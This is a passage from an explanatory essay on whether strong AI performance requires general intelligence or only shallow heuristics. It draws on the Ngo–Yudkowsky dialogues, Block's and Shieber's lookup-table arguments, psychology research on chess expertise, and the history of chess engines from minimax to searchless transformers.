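# Shallow Heuristics or General Intelligence: What Impressive AI Performance Requires

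## The question and what "shallow" and "deep" mean

Over the decades, researchers and others have claimed that various tasks, including master-level chess and fluent conversation, require general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems across many unfamiliar fields. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs can now do many of these tasks, and some of these programs turned out to be fairly narrow and simple, relying largely on heuristics. A heuristic is a rule or learned pattern that usually gives a good answer in familiar situations without working the problem out. Most of these heuristics were also domain-specific, meaning they were useful in one field, such as chess, but of little help in others. It is an open question which tasks require more than such heuristics.

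Richard Ngo, who was working on AI governance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued over this question in a chatroom in the autumn of 2021. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the logs, and its index lists "shallow cognition" versus "deep generality" as a subject of the 4 October exchange. In that exchange, Yudkowsky suspected Ngo of believing that evolution could have made a villager, or even a chimpanzee, into a scientist of the rank of the mathematician John von Neumann by adding brain features specialised for science. Ngo put his own view differently, saying that "domain-specific heuristics and instincts get you a long way". He said evolution could produce someone who beats von Neumann at soccer by working on features specific to soccer, and that the same goes for art and music.

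Yudkowsky doubted that this extends to the hardest science. His example was nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines. He did not expect people to find a way to develop it through shallow thinking alone before they built a deep, general AI. When Ngo asked which mental steps the work would take, Yudkowsky named throwing away the generalisations behind one's earlier answers (and even earlier questions), inventing new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. All this would have to happen in an unfamiliar domain, where it is impractical to simulate a billion practice examples.

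Yudkowsky pictured science as an assembly of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, in which nothing works until every step is there. If that is right, a task's deepest indispensable step determines its required depth, which is the shallowest cognition with which anyone or anything can do the task to a given standard. He could imagine a skilled scientist that thinks "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute" instead of one deep thought an hour, though it would surprise him.

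Ngo countered that if heuristics could make specialised AI better at research than a person who reasons poorly, they could probably make it better than an Einstein too. The two people have brains of nearly the same design, so the gap between them is small on any broad scale of minds, and it would be an odd coincidence if AI got stuck inside it. Ngo expected specialised AI to overtake the poor reasoner before general AI arrived. He had already written, in notes that he and Yudkowsky discussed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, that he expected AI to become superhuman at many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky avoided the coincidence by placing the limit of heuristics below the poor reasoner.

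They also differed over how much of technology comes from tinkering. Ngo granted that tinkering can produce better ploughs but never relativity, but he thought early engines had not relied much on deep principles. Yudkowsky replied that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat. The history supports Ngo more than he noticed at the time. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics, although James Watt's far more efficient design did follow careful measurements of heat. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, thought much of the dispute depended on whether "deep generality" is a good concept. That worry is fair, since people use "deep" to mean several things.

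### The machinery in brief

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph. Each layer of the network combines and transforms what it receives, and the last layer gives the answer, perhaps "cat". Engineers train the network with a procedure called gradient descent. They run examples through the network, measure how wrong its answers are, and have a computer change every adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. Engineers don't write the resulting rules by hand, so they can't simply look up what the rules are.

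A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Ngo and Yudkowsky kept returning to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky took it partly as a sign that its task needed shallower thinking than he had supposed.

A search program instead tries possible moves or steps and compares where they lead. It can seldom follow every line to the end, so it needs an evaluation function, a formula or network that scores a position or partial solution without searching further. A crude one for chess adds up the values of the pieces. In many systems, a trained network proposes or scores moves and a search checks them. Some also generate their own training examples through self-play, playing games against themselves.

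### Four meanings of "deep"

In one sense, thinking is deep when it takes many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper is deep in this sense, even though it isn't profound. The "deep" in "deep learning" also has this sense, since it refers to networks with many layers.

Other people mean planning at run time. A system plans when it works out the consequences of its options at the moment of choosing, instead of producing a response that training has already fixed. In their first conversation, in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky touched on a practical mark of the difference. An operator can run MuZero, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind, with a deeper search and get stronger play from the same network. GPT-3 had no such dial. (Newer language models do have something like one, since they can write out more or fewer intermediate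 steps before answering.)

Abstraction is a separate concept, and means using one idea in place of many cases. Yudkowsky's example was a child learning that the order of addition doesn't matter. Some children see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 and immediately understand that the same holds for all numbers. Others need to see it with apples, and then again with money.

Finally, "deep" can mean transfer, which is success on tasks that differ from those in training. Transfer describes results, whereas serial steps, planning and abstraction describe how a system gets them.

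A program can easily be deep in some senses and shallow in others. For example, a tic-tac-toe program can follow every possible continuation to the end of the game. It plans, takes many steps, and plays perfectly from positions its programmer never considered. Yet nothing in it represents the idea of a fork, a move that threatens two lines at once, even though it makes forks whenever they win. With a bigger game and a faster computer, the same kind of program may look many moves ahead without forming any abstractions.

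Abstract patterns tend to transfer to new situations. On 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why people still pursue goals coherently in a world so unlike the one they evolved in. Ngo thought this required either strong similarities between the two environments or an ability to reflect on one's own goals. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that a very simple pattern can carry over even when the similarities are weak, and that the structure that explains why a large thing works is much smaller than the thing itself. His point plausibly applies beyond goals, since a rule with few parts has few ways to fail when the environment changes. But a system that handles new situations is not necessarily using abstraction. The tic-tac-toe program handles positions that are new to it by brute repetition.

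In the dispute between the two men, it is useful to apply "shallow" and "deep" to whole ways of getting answers. Shallow cognition gets answers from many stored patterns or simple repeated steps, and forms few abstractions that carry over to new problems. Deep cognition forms abstractions, new representations and plans that still work when the problem changes.

### A case mildly outside the data

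Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed on a test for shallow understanding. In their conversation of 5 September, Ngo suggested that an AI might have only a shallow understanding of how its actions affect the world, and Yudkowsky asked what he meant by "shallow". Yudkowsky proposed that it meant the system had memorised many patterns from a large dataset, which one could confirm by giving it an example mildly outside the dataset and watching it fail. Ngo replied, "Roughly speaking, yes."

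Yudkowsky ran into trouble with the test almost as soon as he stated it, because it is hard to say how far outside the training data counts as "mildly" outside. He wanted to say that a successor to GPT-3 might well learn to answer "27 * 18" and still fail to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, had just shown that the two problems are very close together for such a system. A blue car is outside a dataset of red cars, yet Yudkowsky argued that no one could train a system to drive red cars well and end up with one that cannot drive blue ones. Distance therefore has to refer to what the task demands, which is often what is in doubt. Length is a cleaner measure. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, trained with a window of roughly 380 word-pieces and then worked with about 4,000. Another factor of ten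 would not have surprised him, though it would have slightly surprised Ngo.

When a system handles familiar cases well but fails just outside its training data, the failure is good evidence that what it learned doesn't extend beyond that data. It is weaker evidence about why. Ngo described an imaginary AI that analyses experiments very well for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing when left running for a month. Its reasoning might be powerful and general over short periods, but it lacks long-term memory because nobody trained it to have one.

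People fail the test too. Yudkowsky mentioned the physicist Richard Feynman's story of students who had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised but did not realise that this applied to sunlight reflected off water. The students had general intelligence but had learned their optics shallowly.

A pass is even harder to interpret. It shows transfer in one direction, and only if the case was new, which is difficult to establish for a model trained on much of the internet. It also doesn't show what method produced it, as the tic-tac-toe program demonstrates.

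### A machine made of memory

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) gave an extreme example of the gap between how a machine behaves and the method it uses. He was arguing against the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if a judge who converses with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which at least one party talks sense throughout. To keep the answers consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine does little more than look up replies. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge types again, it looks up the conversations that begin with all three lines.

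Such a machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of all its clever remarks beforehand. Block compared it to a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are superb, but they aren't evidence of his own skill at chess. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

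The obvious objection to Block's machine is that its list of conversations would be too large to build. Block himself calculated that if there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour-long conversation contains a hundred sentences, the list holds (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

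That answer works against a definition, but it doesn't much help someone wondering about a real computer. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) calculated how long a conversation a machine could handle using only stored replies. A table that covers every conversation *n* bits long needs on the order of 2^*n* entries. Physicists estimate that the whole universe can store about 10^120 bits, and Shieber raised this to 10^200 to be safe. Setting 2^*n* equal to 10^200 gives an *n* of about 670. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the table could cover conversations of only about 140 words, less than a minute of talk.

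A judge can try only a sample of conversations, but by Shieber's formula, a system that talks sense in fewer than half of all possible conversations has only about one chance in 10^27 of doing so in three quarters of a random thousand. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) cut the permitted length further by accounting for communication time.

Any real system that keeps up a sensible conversation must therefore compress, computing its replies from something vastly smaller than the table. Shieber added that such a system is intelligent, which seems to go too far, because there is more than one way to compress. A system might store a few general principles, or it might store a great many partial rules that each cover some of the cases. Block had seen the second possibility. He suggested that a fairly small table combined with a bag of conversational tricks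 might be enough to match an ordinary distracted person. He thought that tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but postponing it may be enough for a given task.

The size argument has no force in a small domain. Tic-tac-toe allows fewer than a million sequences of moves, and a table of them fits easily on a phone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, used the game to explain why perfect predictions do not settle what is inside a system. A lookup table could give the next board every time, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. A world model is an internal representation of how a domain works that a system uses to predict what follows from what. Li and colleagues credit a network with a world model only if some simple function can read the state of the world from the network's internal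 activity. They call the model learned only if, in addition, no equally simple function can read that state directly from the input. Researchers check these conditions by examining the network's internals. Li and colleagues also note that the real worry in many arguments about world models is whether good performance will last beyond the cases in the test.

### Skill, and the cost of getting it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, drew a different distinction, between skill at a task and the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. He argued that developers can produce skill at any fixed task by building in their own knowledge of it or by supplying practically unlimited training data, so a high score by itself is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill across a range of tasks,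 given the knowledge it started with, the experience it received and how far it had to generalise. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this distinction without naming it. Ngo proposed giving someone at the tenth percentile of human intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then testing whether that person answers questions about inflation and prices better than GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned its answers by studying a textbook. In a fair comparison, he argued, the person would read a thousand online arguments about inflation, practise writing new ones, and be told each time whether they sounded real. He expected people to learn faster than GPT-3 this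 way but still to need about a year. He agreed that GPT-3 had greater breadth, but thought that breadth was worth little without the depth that even this person has.

Chollet's measure of learning efficiency suits the question of whether a system is intelligent. It is less suited to the question of what a task requires, because a system that needed ten million games to learn a skill can still perform well. If developers can produce the skill by training a system on enough data, then the task does not require efficient learning, though people may need it to do the task.

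### The shallow theorem-prover

Yudkowsky gave the boldest example of what a system with shallow skills might do. In their conversation of 5 September, he and Ngo were discussing which feats an AI could manage without dangerous kinds of thought. Yudkowsky imagined a case where a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous and very hard statement about the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum, would be enough to save the world. He thought a plausible way to get the proof would be to build a "shallow mind" that has memorised masses of relatively shallow proof patterns through self-play. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as people do, but would make up the difference through width of memory and depth of search. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his understanding of intelligence ruled it out.

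Such a machine might write machine-readable proofs, in which a checking program accepts or rejects every step. The machine would use stored patterns to choose likely next steps, try them, and back out of dead ends. The patterns can be unreliable as long as a right step is among the candidates often enough, but the worse they are, the more the machine has to search. Suppose a proof takes forty steps. With ten candidates at each step, there are 10^40 paths, far too many to try. If the patterns cut the candidates to two, there are about a trillion paths, which a large computer can manage.

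Yudkowsky added that human mathematicians pursue goals, proving smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and that a store of patterns like GPT-3's does not do this by itself. The machine would need an outer framework to direct its search, like that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by self-play. Ngo was instead thinking of a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps understands nothing else. Such a mind would be deep but domain-specific, so depth need not come with generality. By October Ngo was predicting that shallow methods would work for mathematics, as for Go, and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics seems shallower than science.

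They set science apart partly because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a program can check a formal proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments to distinguish between them, which is itself a kind of planning. Yudkowsky allowed for a middle case in which an AI only looks for patterns in data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran.

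## Human specialists: how far trained instinct goes in people

Ngo's claim that domain-specific instincts can achieve a lot was first of all about people. A professional footballer would certainly have beaten von Neumann at soccer, but it is less obvious what the footballer has that von Neumann lacked, and whether it is as narrow as Ngo suggested. Psychologists have studied this kind of question most closely in chess, partly because Elo ratings, which are calculated from players' results, measure skill well. Chess also looks like pure reasoning, which makes it a harder test of Ngo's claim than soccer.

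### What a chess master sees

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players choose their moves. He found that masters considered no more moves and looked no further ahead, but the moves they considered were better. Masters could also rebuild a position from memory almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to set it up from memory. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage also disappeared, so the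 master evidently did not have a better memory in general.

Chase and Simon explained the result by chunks, which are familiar groups of items remembered as single units. Short-term memory holds only about seven units, but one unit can be the label for a group of pieces, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed the players as they placed the pieces. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a colour. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one about as often as chance would predict. The master's first chunk in these positions averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner, and over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three stereotyped kinds.

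The master also recalled more chunks than the others, about eight against the beginner's five, although the theory predicted that only the size of the chunks would differ. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into larger structures, or fill in some pieces by knowing where they usually stand.

Chunks help with playing as well as remembering, because a player learns which moves tend to be good when a given pattern is on the board. Chunks are therefore heuristics, and a master has tens of thousands of them. They can be very specialised. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, players do about one standard deviation worse in positions from openings they don't use, so a grandmaster plays only as well as a master in those positions.

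The 1973 study tested only three players, and Simon later corrected its finding about random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 study, in which the master placed two pieces and the beginner three. The advantage on random boards is small, however. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about five more pieces from real positions but only about one more from random ones. A lead of 400 points is large enough that the stronger player can expect to score about ten points in every eleven games against the weaker one.

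The correction supports chunking. Even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by accident, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. Masters' advantage on random boards is harder to explain if they rely only on a high-level grasp of the position, since a random position has no high-level structure. The same effect appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found that experts in fields including music and programming outdid novices on scrambled material in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after an adjustment for unpublished results.

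### Chess skill and intelligence

Intelligence tests predict chess skill only weakly, which suggests that the skill is not mostly general intelligence. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and four broad mental abilities. That correlation accounts for about 6% of the differences in skill. A correction published under the same title (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2018) lowered the average to 0.22, and two of the four abilities (acquired knowledge and processing speed) no longer had a statistically significant link to chess skill.

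The link is strongest among people who are still learning. In the original analysis, the correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems, was 0.32 in young people and 0.11 in adults. One would expect this if general ability matters most before a player has built up a store of patterns. But the adults all had official rankings, while most of the young people did not, so age and skill are hard to separate. The ranked players also differed less from one another in skill, which by itself lowers a correlation. In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, the average was about 120, so the data provide little evidence about how far someone of ordinary or low intelligence could get.

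### Does practice at one thing help with another?

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of mental ability, equivalent to seven or eight IQ points. This could be because chess makes people cleverer or because clever people take it up. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed experiments that gave children chess or music lessons and then tested them for improvement in distant subjects, which psychologists call far transfer.

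On average, children who took chess lessons did better at other skills than comparison groups by 0.34 standard deviations, and children who took music lessons did better by 0.16. But many of these experiments gave the comparison group no new activity, so the children taking lessons may have done better because they were excited or expected to improve. In experiments where the comparison group also started something new, such as dance, the effect of music fell to 0.03. Only one chess experiment had such a comparison group, and it found an effect of 0.10, so there is little good evidence about chess.

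Music training has been tested far more. Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, covered 54 studies and 6,984 children and again found almost no effect when the comparison group had its own activity. Román-Caballero, Vadillo and colleagues (2022), in *Please don't stop the music*, objected that most of those studies did not involve learning an instrument. Counting only instrumental lessons, they found a benefit of 0.26 standard deviations, though they said that good studies were still scarce. According to *Cognitive enrichment through art*, the gains were in skills such as literacy and short-term memory, while general intelligence and mathematics did not improve. So even the more hopeful analysis gives little reason to think that musicians become good at music by raising their general intelligence.

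This fits Ngo's picture of what practice produces. General intelligence may still help people learn chess or the violin, even if practicing them doesn't make people more intelligent in general.

### A musical savant

Savants, people with one outstanding skill and severe difficulties in most other things, come closest to separating a skill from general intelligence. In 1985, the psychologists John Sloboda, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor described NP, an autistic man in his early twenties who had very little language and scored far below average on intelligence tests. Yet he could play a piano piece by Edvard Grieg, more than sixty bars long, almost note for note about twelve minutes after first hearing it. They also tested a professional pianist, who remembered much less of it.

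Like the chess master, NP relied on the patterns of his field rather than memorizing music note by note. When the psychologists tested him on a short piece by Béla Bartók, built on a scale that lacks the familiar keys and harmonies of Grieg's music, he did much worse.

NP is good evidence for Ngo, since someone with little general ability outdid a trained professional at a demanding musical task. His case also counts against the view that people must use general intelligence to *acquire* such instincts, because he had somehow learned the patterns of Western harmony. But remembering and playing music is only part of musicianship, and savants are rare. His case shows that a narrow talent for learning can be enough for some skills, not how most musicians learn.

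### An archipelago of experts

Daniel Kilov of the Australian National University has turned findings like these into a general theory of the mind. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) responded to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who had argued the year before that real intelligence does "more with less". Their example was the inverse square law, a single idea that covers gravity, electric charge and the loudness of sound. They contrasted this with a mere collection of specialised calculators. Kilov replied that human experts mostly are such collections. He compared an expert's mind to an archipelago, with separate islands of skill and few bridges between them. He concluded that an AI made of millions of narrow modules should count as generally intelligent too.

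Much of Kilov's evidence concerns experts just outside their specialities. Radiologists, who search X-ray images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart patients. When psychologists changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting. Experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov thinks experts look flexible because they have met so many variations that little is new to them.

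He also cites a classic experiment on analogy by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Their volunteers had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some volunteers had just read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version, only 3 of 15 found the answer when nobody told them that the story was relevant. In another, the researchers told them it was, and 76% reached at least a partial solution.

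These results are strong evidence against the idea that experts usually reason from a few deep principles, but weaker evidence against the idea that people *can* do so. Most of Gick and Holyoak's volunteers could use the abstract idea once somebody pointed them to it, but they weren't in the habit of noticing it themselves. Kilov accepts that the inverse square law is a real case of doing more with less. And a bridge expert who struggles with a new rule has still understood it from a sentence or two of explanation, which stored bridge patterns don't make possible.

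Kilov's example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov also supports his argument less than he suggests. In 1998 Kasparov could only draw 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, because this time each man had a computer to calculate tactics for him. Kilov infers that Kasparov's superiority had rested on recognising patterns and calculating fast. But six games is a small sample, and calculating is a kind of planning, which stored patterns alone don't provide. The match may show that Kasparov's advantage was narrow, but not that it was shallow in every sense.

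### Heuristics all the way down?

Some people go further than Kilov and object that nobody has shown human intelligence to be anything except heuristics. Evolution tends to produce whatever works well enough, so one would expect to find heuristics in a brain. On this view, whenever someone finds a heuristic for an ability, people who distinguish intelligence from heuristics stop saying that the ability needs intelligence, and eventually no such abilities will be left and humans won't count as intelligent either.

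The objection is a good one against anyone who treats intelligence as a special ingredient, but Ngo's claim was about *domain-specific* heuristics, and heuristics can also be general. "Try a simpler version of the problem first" and "copy whoever is good at this" are rules of thumb that help in nearly any field. If the human mind consists of heuristics, some of them must be for learning, because people become competent at things their early ancestors never did, such as driving or reading. The list need not shrink to nothing, either. Chollet's measure was how quickly someone learns an unfamiliar task, which can be assessed regardless of what the brain is made of.

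### Learning a skill and inventing a field

Defenders of general intelligence can therefore accept nearly everything above about skilled performance. They reply that specialists need general abilities to acquire their instincts. A chess master knows tens of thousands of chess patterns, which evolution had no chance to supply. The master learned them through years of practice, using abilities that would also have worked for learning law or medicine.

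This seems right for most people, though learning clearly takes more than general reasoning. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that 24% of the players they studied who had started chess by age 12 reached international level, compared with 2% of those who started later. Adults reason better than children, so if learning chess depended mainly on reasoning, late starters would probably not do so badly. They have fewer years to practise, but their disadvantage remained when researchers controlled for the amount of training.

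The other part of the reply is that people invent the fields in which they specialise. Von Neumann would have lost at soccer, but he helped found game theory, in which thousands of economists have since made careers. He had no existing game-theory patterns to draw on.

In reply, Kilov favours the theory that creative people produce many ideas without being able to predict well which will succeed, and that they and others then keep the few good ones. As this theory predicts, a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. People who make several breakthroughs may just be lucky. Kilov compares them to the people who get at least fifteen heads when ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times. He estimates that about ten people would do so, but the correct number is about 200, which strengthens his point.

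Luck probably explains when a scientist's best work comes, but it explains less well who produces such work. The study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues that Kilov cites for the random timing also found that scientists differ in how much impact they tend to get out of an idea, and that this difference stays stable over a career. And generating ideas blindly works only if somebody can recognise a good one, which is difficult in a field that doesn't exist yet.

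Some fields developed without a great inventor. Chess grew out of an Indian war game over many centuries, as players in different countries altered the rules and kept the changes they liked. Even the engineers who sent people to the moon relied on colleagues who had spent decades building rockets. Part of what looks like one person's general intelligence consists of methods that other people worked out earlier.

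Human evidence cannot show whether narrow heuristics would be enough to invent a field like game theory, because everyone who has invented one also had a general ability to learn. Ngo's claim holds up well for performing a skill, and chess programs allow a cleaner test of it because they have no general abilities.

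## Chess: counting positions instead of understanding them

While psychologists studied how chess masters think, computer scientists were trying to build machines that could beat them, and many expected that such a machine would have to reproduce a good deal of human thought. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of the human intellect. Simon, who later studied chunking, had forecast a year earlier that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

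In his 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon mentioned a device that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Nobody had to call that device intelligent, since a short list of rules covers the whole ending. But Shannon wrote that a machine that played all of chess well would force people either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

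In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that could do so would have general intelligence and be as moody as a person. If someone offered it a game, it might answer that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter thought that real intelligence depends on being able to step back from a task and see it as a whole, and that a program with that ability could not be confined to chess.

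### Minimax and alpha-beta

The method that refuted Hofstadter's prediction was about twenty years old when he made it. Suppose you have three possible moves and your opponent has three replies to each. An evaluation function scores each of the nine resulting positions in pawns, so +3 means you are about three pawns ahead.

| Your move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | What the move is worth |
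|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +2 | skipped | skipped | at most +2 |
| C | +6 | +1 | skipped | at most +1 |

Move C can lead to +6, but your opponent chooses the reply and will pick the one that is worst for you. A move is therefore worth only the lowest score in its row. The minimax rule is to play the move whose lowest score is highest, which here is A.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. After the program scores the replies to A, you are guaranteed +3. The first reply to B leads to +2, so your opponent can hold you to +2 or less whatever the other replies lead to, and the program drops B. The first reply to C leads to a high score, but the second leads to +1, so the program drops C too. It has scored six positions instead of nine. In a bigger tree it applies the same reasoning at every level, and each reply it skips may have millions of positions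 below it.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve half-moves ahead (six moves by each side) means 35^12, or about 3 × 10^18, lines of play. If the program tries the best moves first, alpha-beta needs to score only about 2 × 35^6 positions, or 4 billion. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take over 500 years and the pruned one less than twenty seconds. Real programs fall between these extremes because they have to guess which moves to try first. Newell and Simon, who had put chess at the core of the intellect, helped to find this way of playing it without relying on intellect. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists them among several people who invented alpha-beta independently.

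### Deep Blue

Kasparov, then the world champion, lost the first game of his February 1996 match against IBM's Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. In May 1997 he played an improved version and lost 3½–2½.

Deep Blue's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described its 1997 version in a 2002 paper, also called *Deep Blue*. The machine was a thirty-node IBM computer with 480 chess chips. It could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, and averaged 126 million in its longer searches during the match. In three minutes it typically searched about twelve half-moves ahead, and much further along forcing lines, such as a series of checks and captures.

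To score a position, the chips looked for about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or a gap in the pawns around a king. The team set most of the weights by hand, with a grandmaster's help. In design slides shown at Hot Chips, an engineering conference, they said they aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books, then add terms to deal with every known weakness of chess computers. Deep Blue's knowledge of chess therefore came from people, and any general intelligence involved belonged to its engineers. Deep Blue had fewer patterns than a human master, but it made up for this by examining more than 20 billion positions in three minutes.

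The computer scientist Ernest Davis reread Hofstadter's book between the two matches. He pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not answer even elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever reach a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only produce an excellent next move. Deep Blue was "deep" in some senses, since it planned and took a huge number of steps, but it formed no abstractions and its ability did not transfer to other tasks.

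Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter had been right about something important. He believed Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step outside the game, find the machine's weaknesses and steer towards them. Davis added that a later program might overcome this ability within chess, and the next one did. So although the ability evidently helped Kasparov, winning at chess did not require it.

Six games are too few to show who was stronger in 1997, but later engines are clearly stronger than any person. Stockfish, the strongest engine, still relies on alpha-beta search, although a small neural network now helps it evaluate positions, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882. The two ratings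 are not strictly comparable, because engines are rated against other engines, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

### What Hofstadter and others made of it

Hofstadter changed his mind before Kasparov had lost a match. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game, he told a New York Times reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In the same report, which ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he explained that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that one can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. He continued to believe that music and literature were different. In 2007 he admitted that he would not have predicted that such a boring kind of program would defeat a world champion.

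Hofstadter had taken the second of Shannon's two options and narrowed what he counted as thinking. Simon took the first, telling the same reporter that he would call what Deep Blue does thinking because it recognises useless moves and discards them, as a person does, rather than following every possible move. He conceded that his forecast had failed because he had expected programs to catch up with people by being selective in this way, and they had done it by brute force.

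The philosopher John Searle thought both men were making too much of it. He argued that chess is mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move, so a machine that plays it well is no more remarkable than a pocket calculator. But Go has the same properties, and computers were still bad at it in 1996, so these properties alone don't explain why computers play chess well. A better explanation is that in chess a rough count of the pieces is a fairly good guide to who is winning, and most blunders lose material within a few moves, so a crude evaluation function and a deep enough search make up for each other's weaknesses.

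Hofstadter's account of his error seems right, and it applies well beyond chess. He had looked at how people play and assumed their method was the only one. Masters need pattern recognition and judgement to play well partly because they can't examine billions of positions.

Progress through brute force was slow, however. Chess programs took about four decades to climb from beginner's level to beating Kasparov, according to Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. Grace estimated that doubling a program's hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points. At that rate, a 400-point lead takes between 100 and 10,000 times as much computing power. This fits poorly with Ngo's claim that the gap between a poor reasoner and an Einstein is small on any broad scale of minds, since programs took forty years to cross the human range in chess. But they did eventually move beyond that range, which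 is what his conclusion depends on.

### Chess without search

Deep Blue combined modest chess knowledge with a gigantic search. DeepMind researchers later built a player with no search at all (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move alone. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move once and picks the move with the highest score.

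The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which requires a whole sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it did not get this score by memorising the answers.

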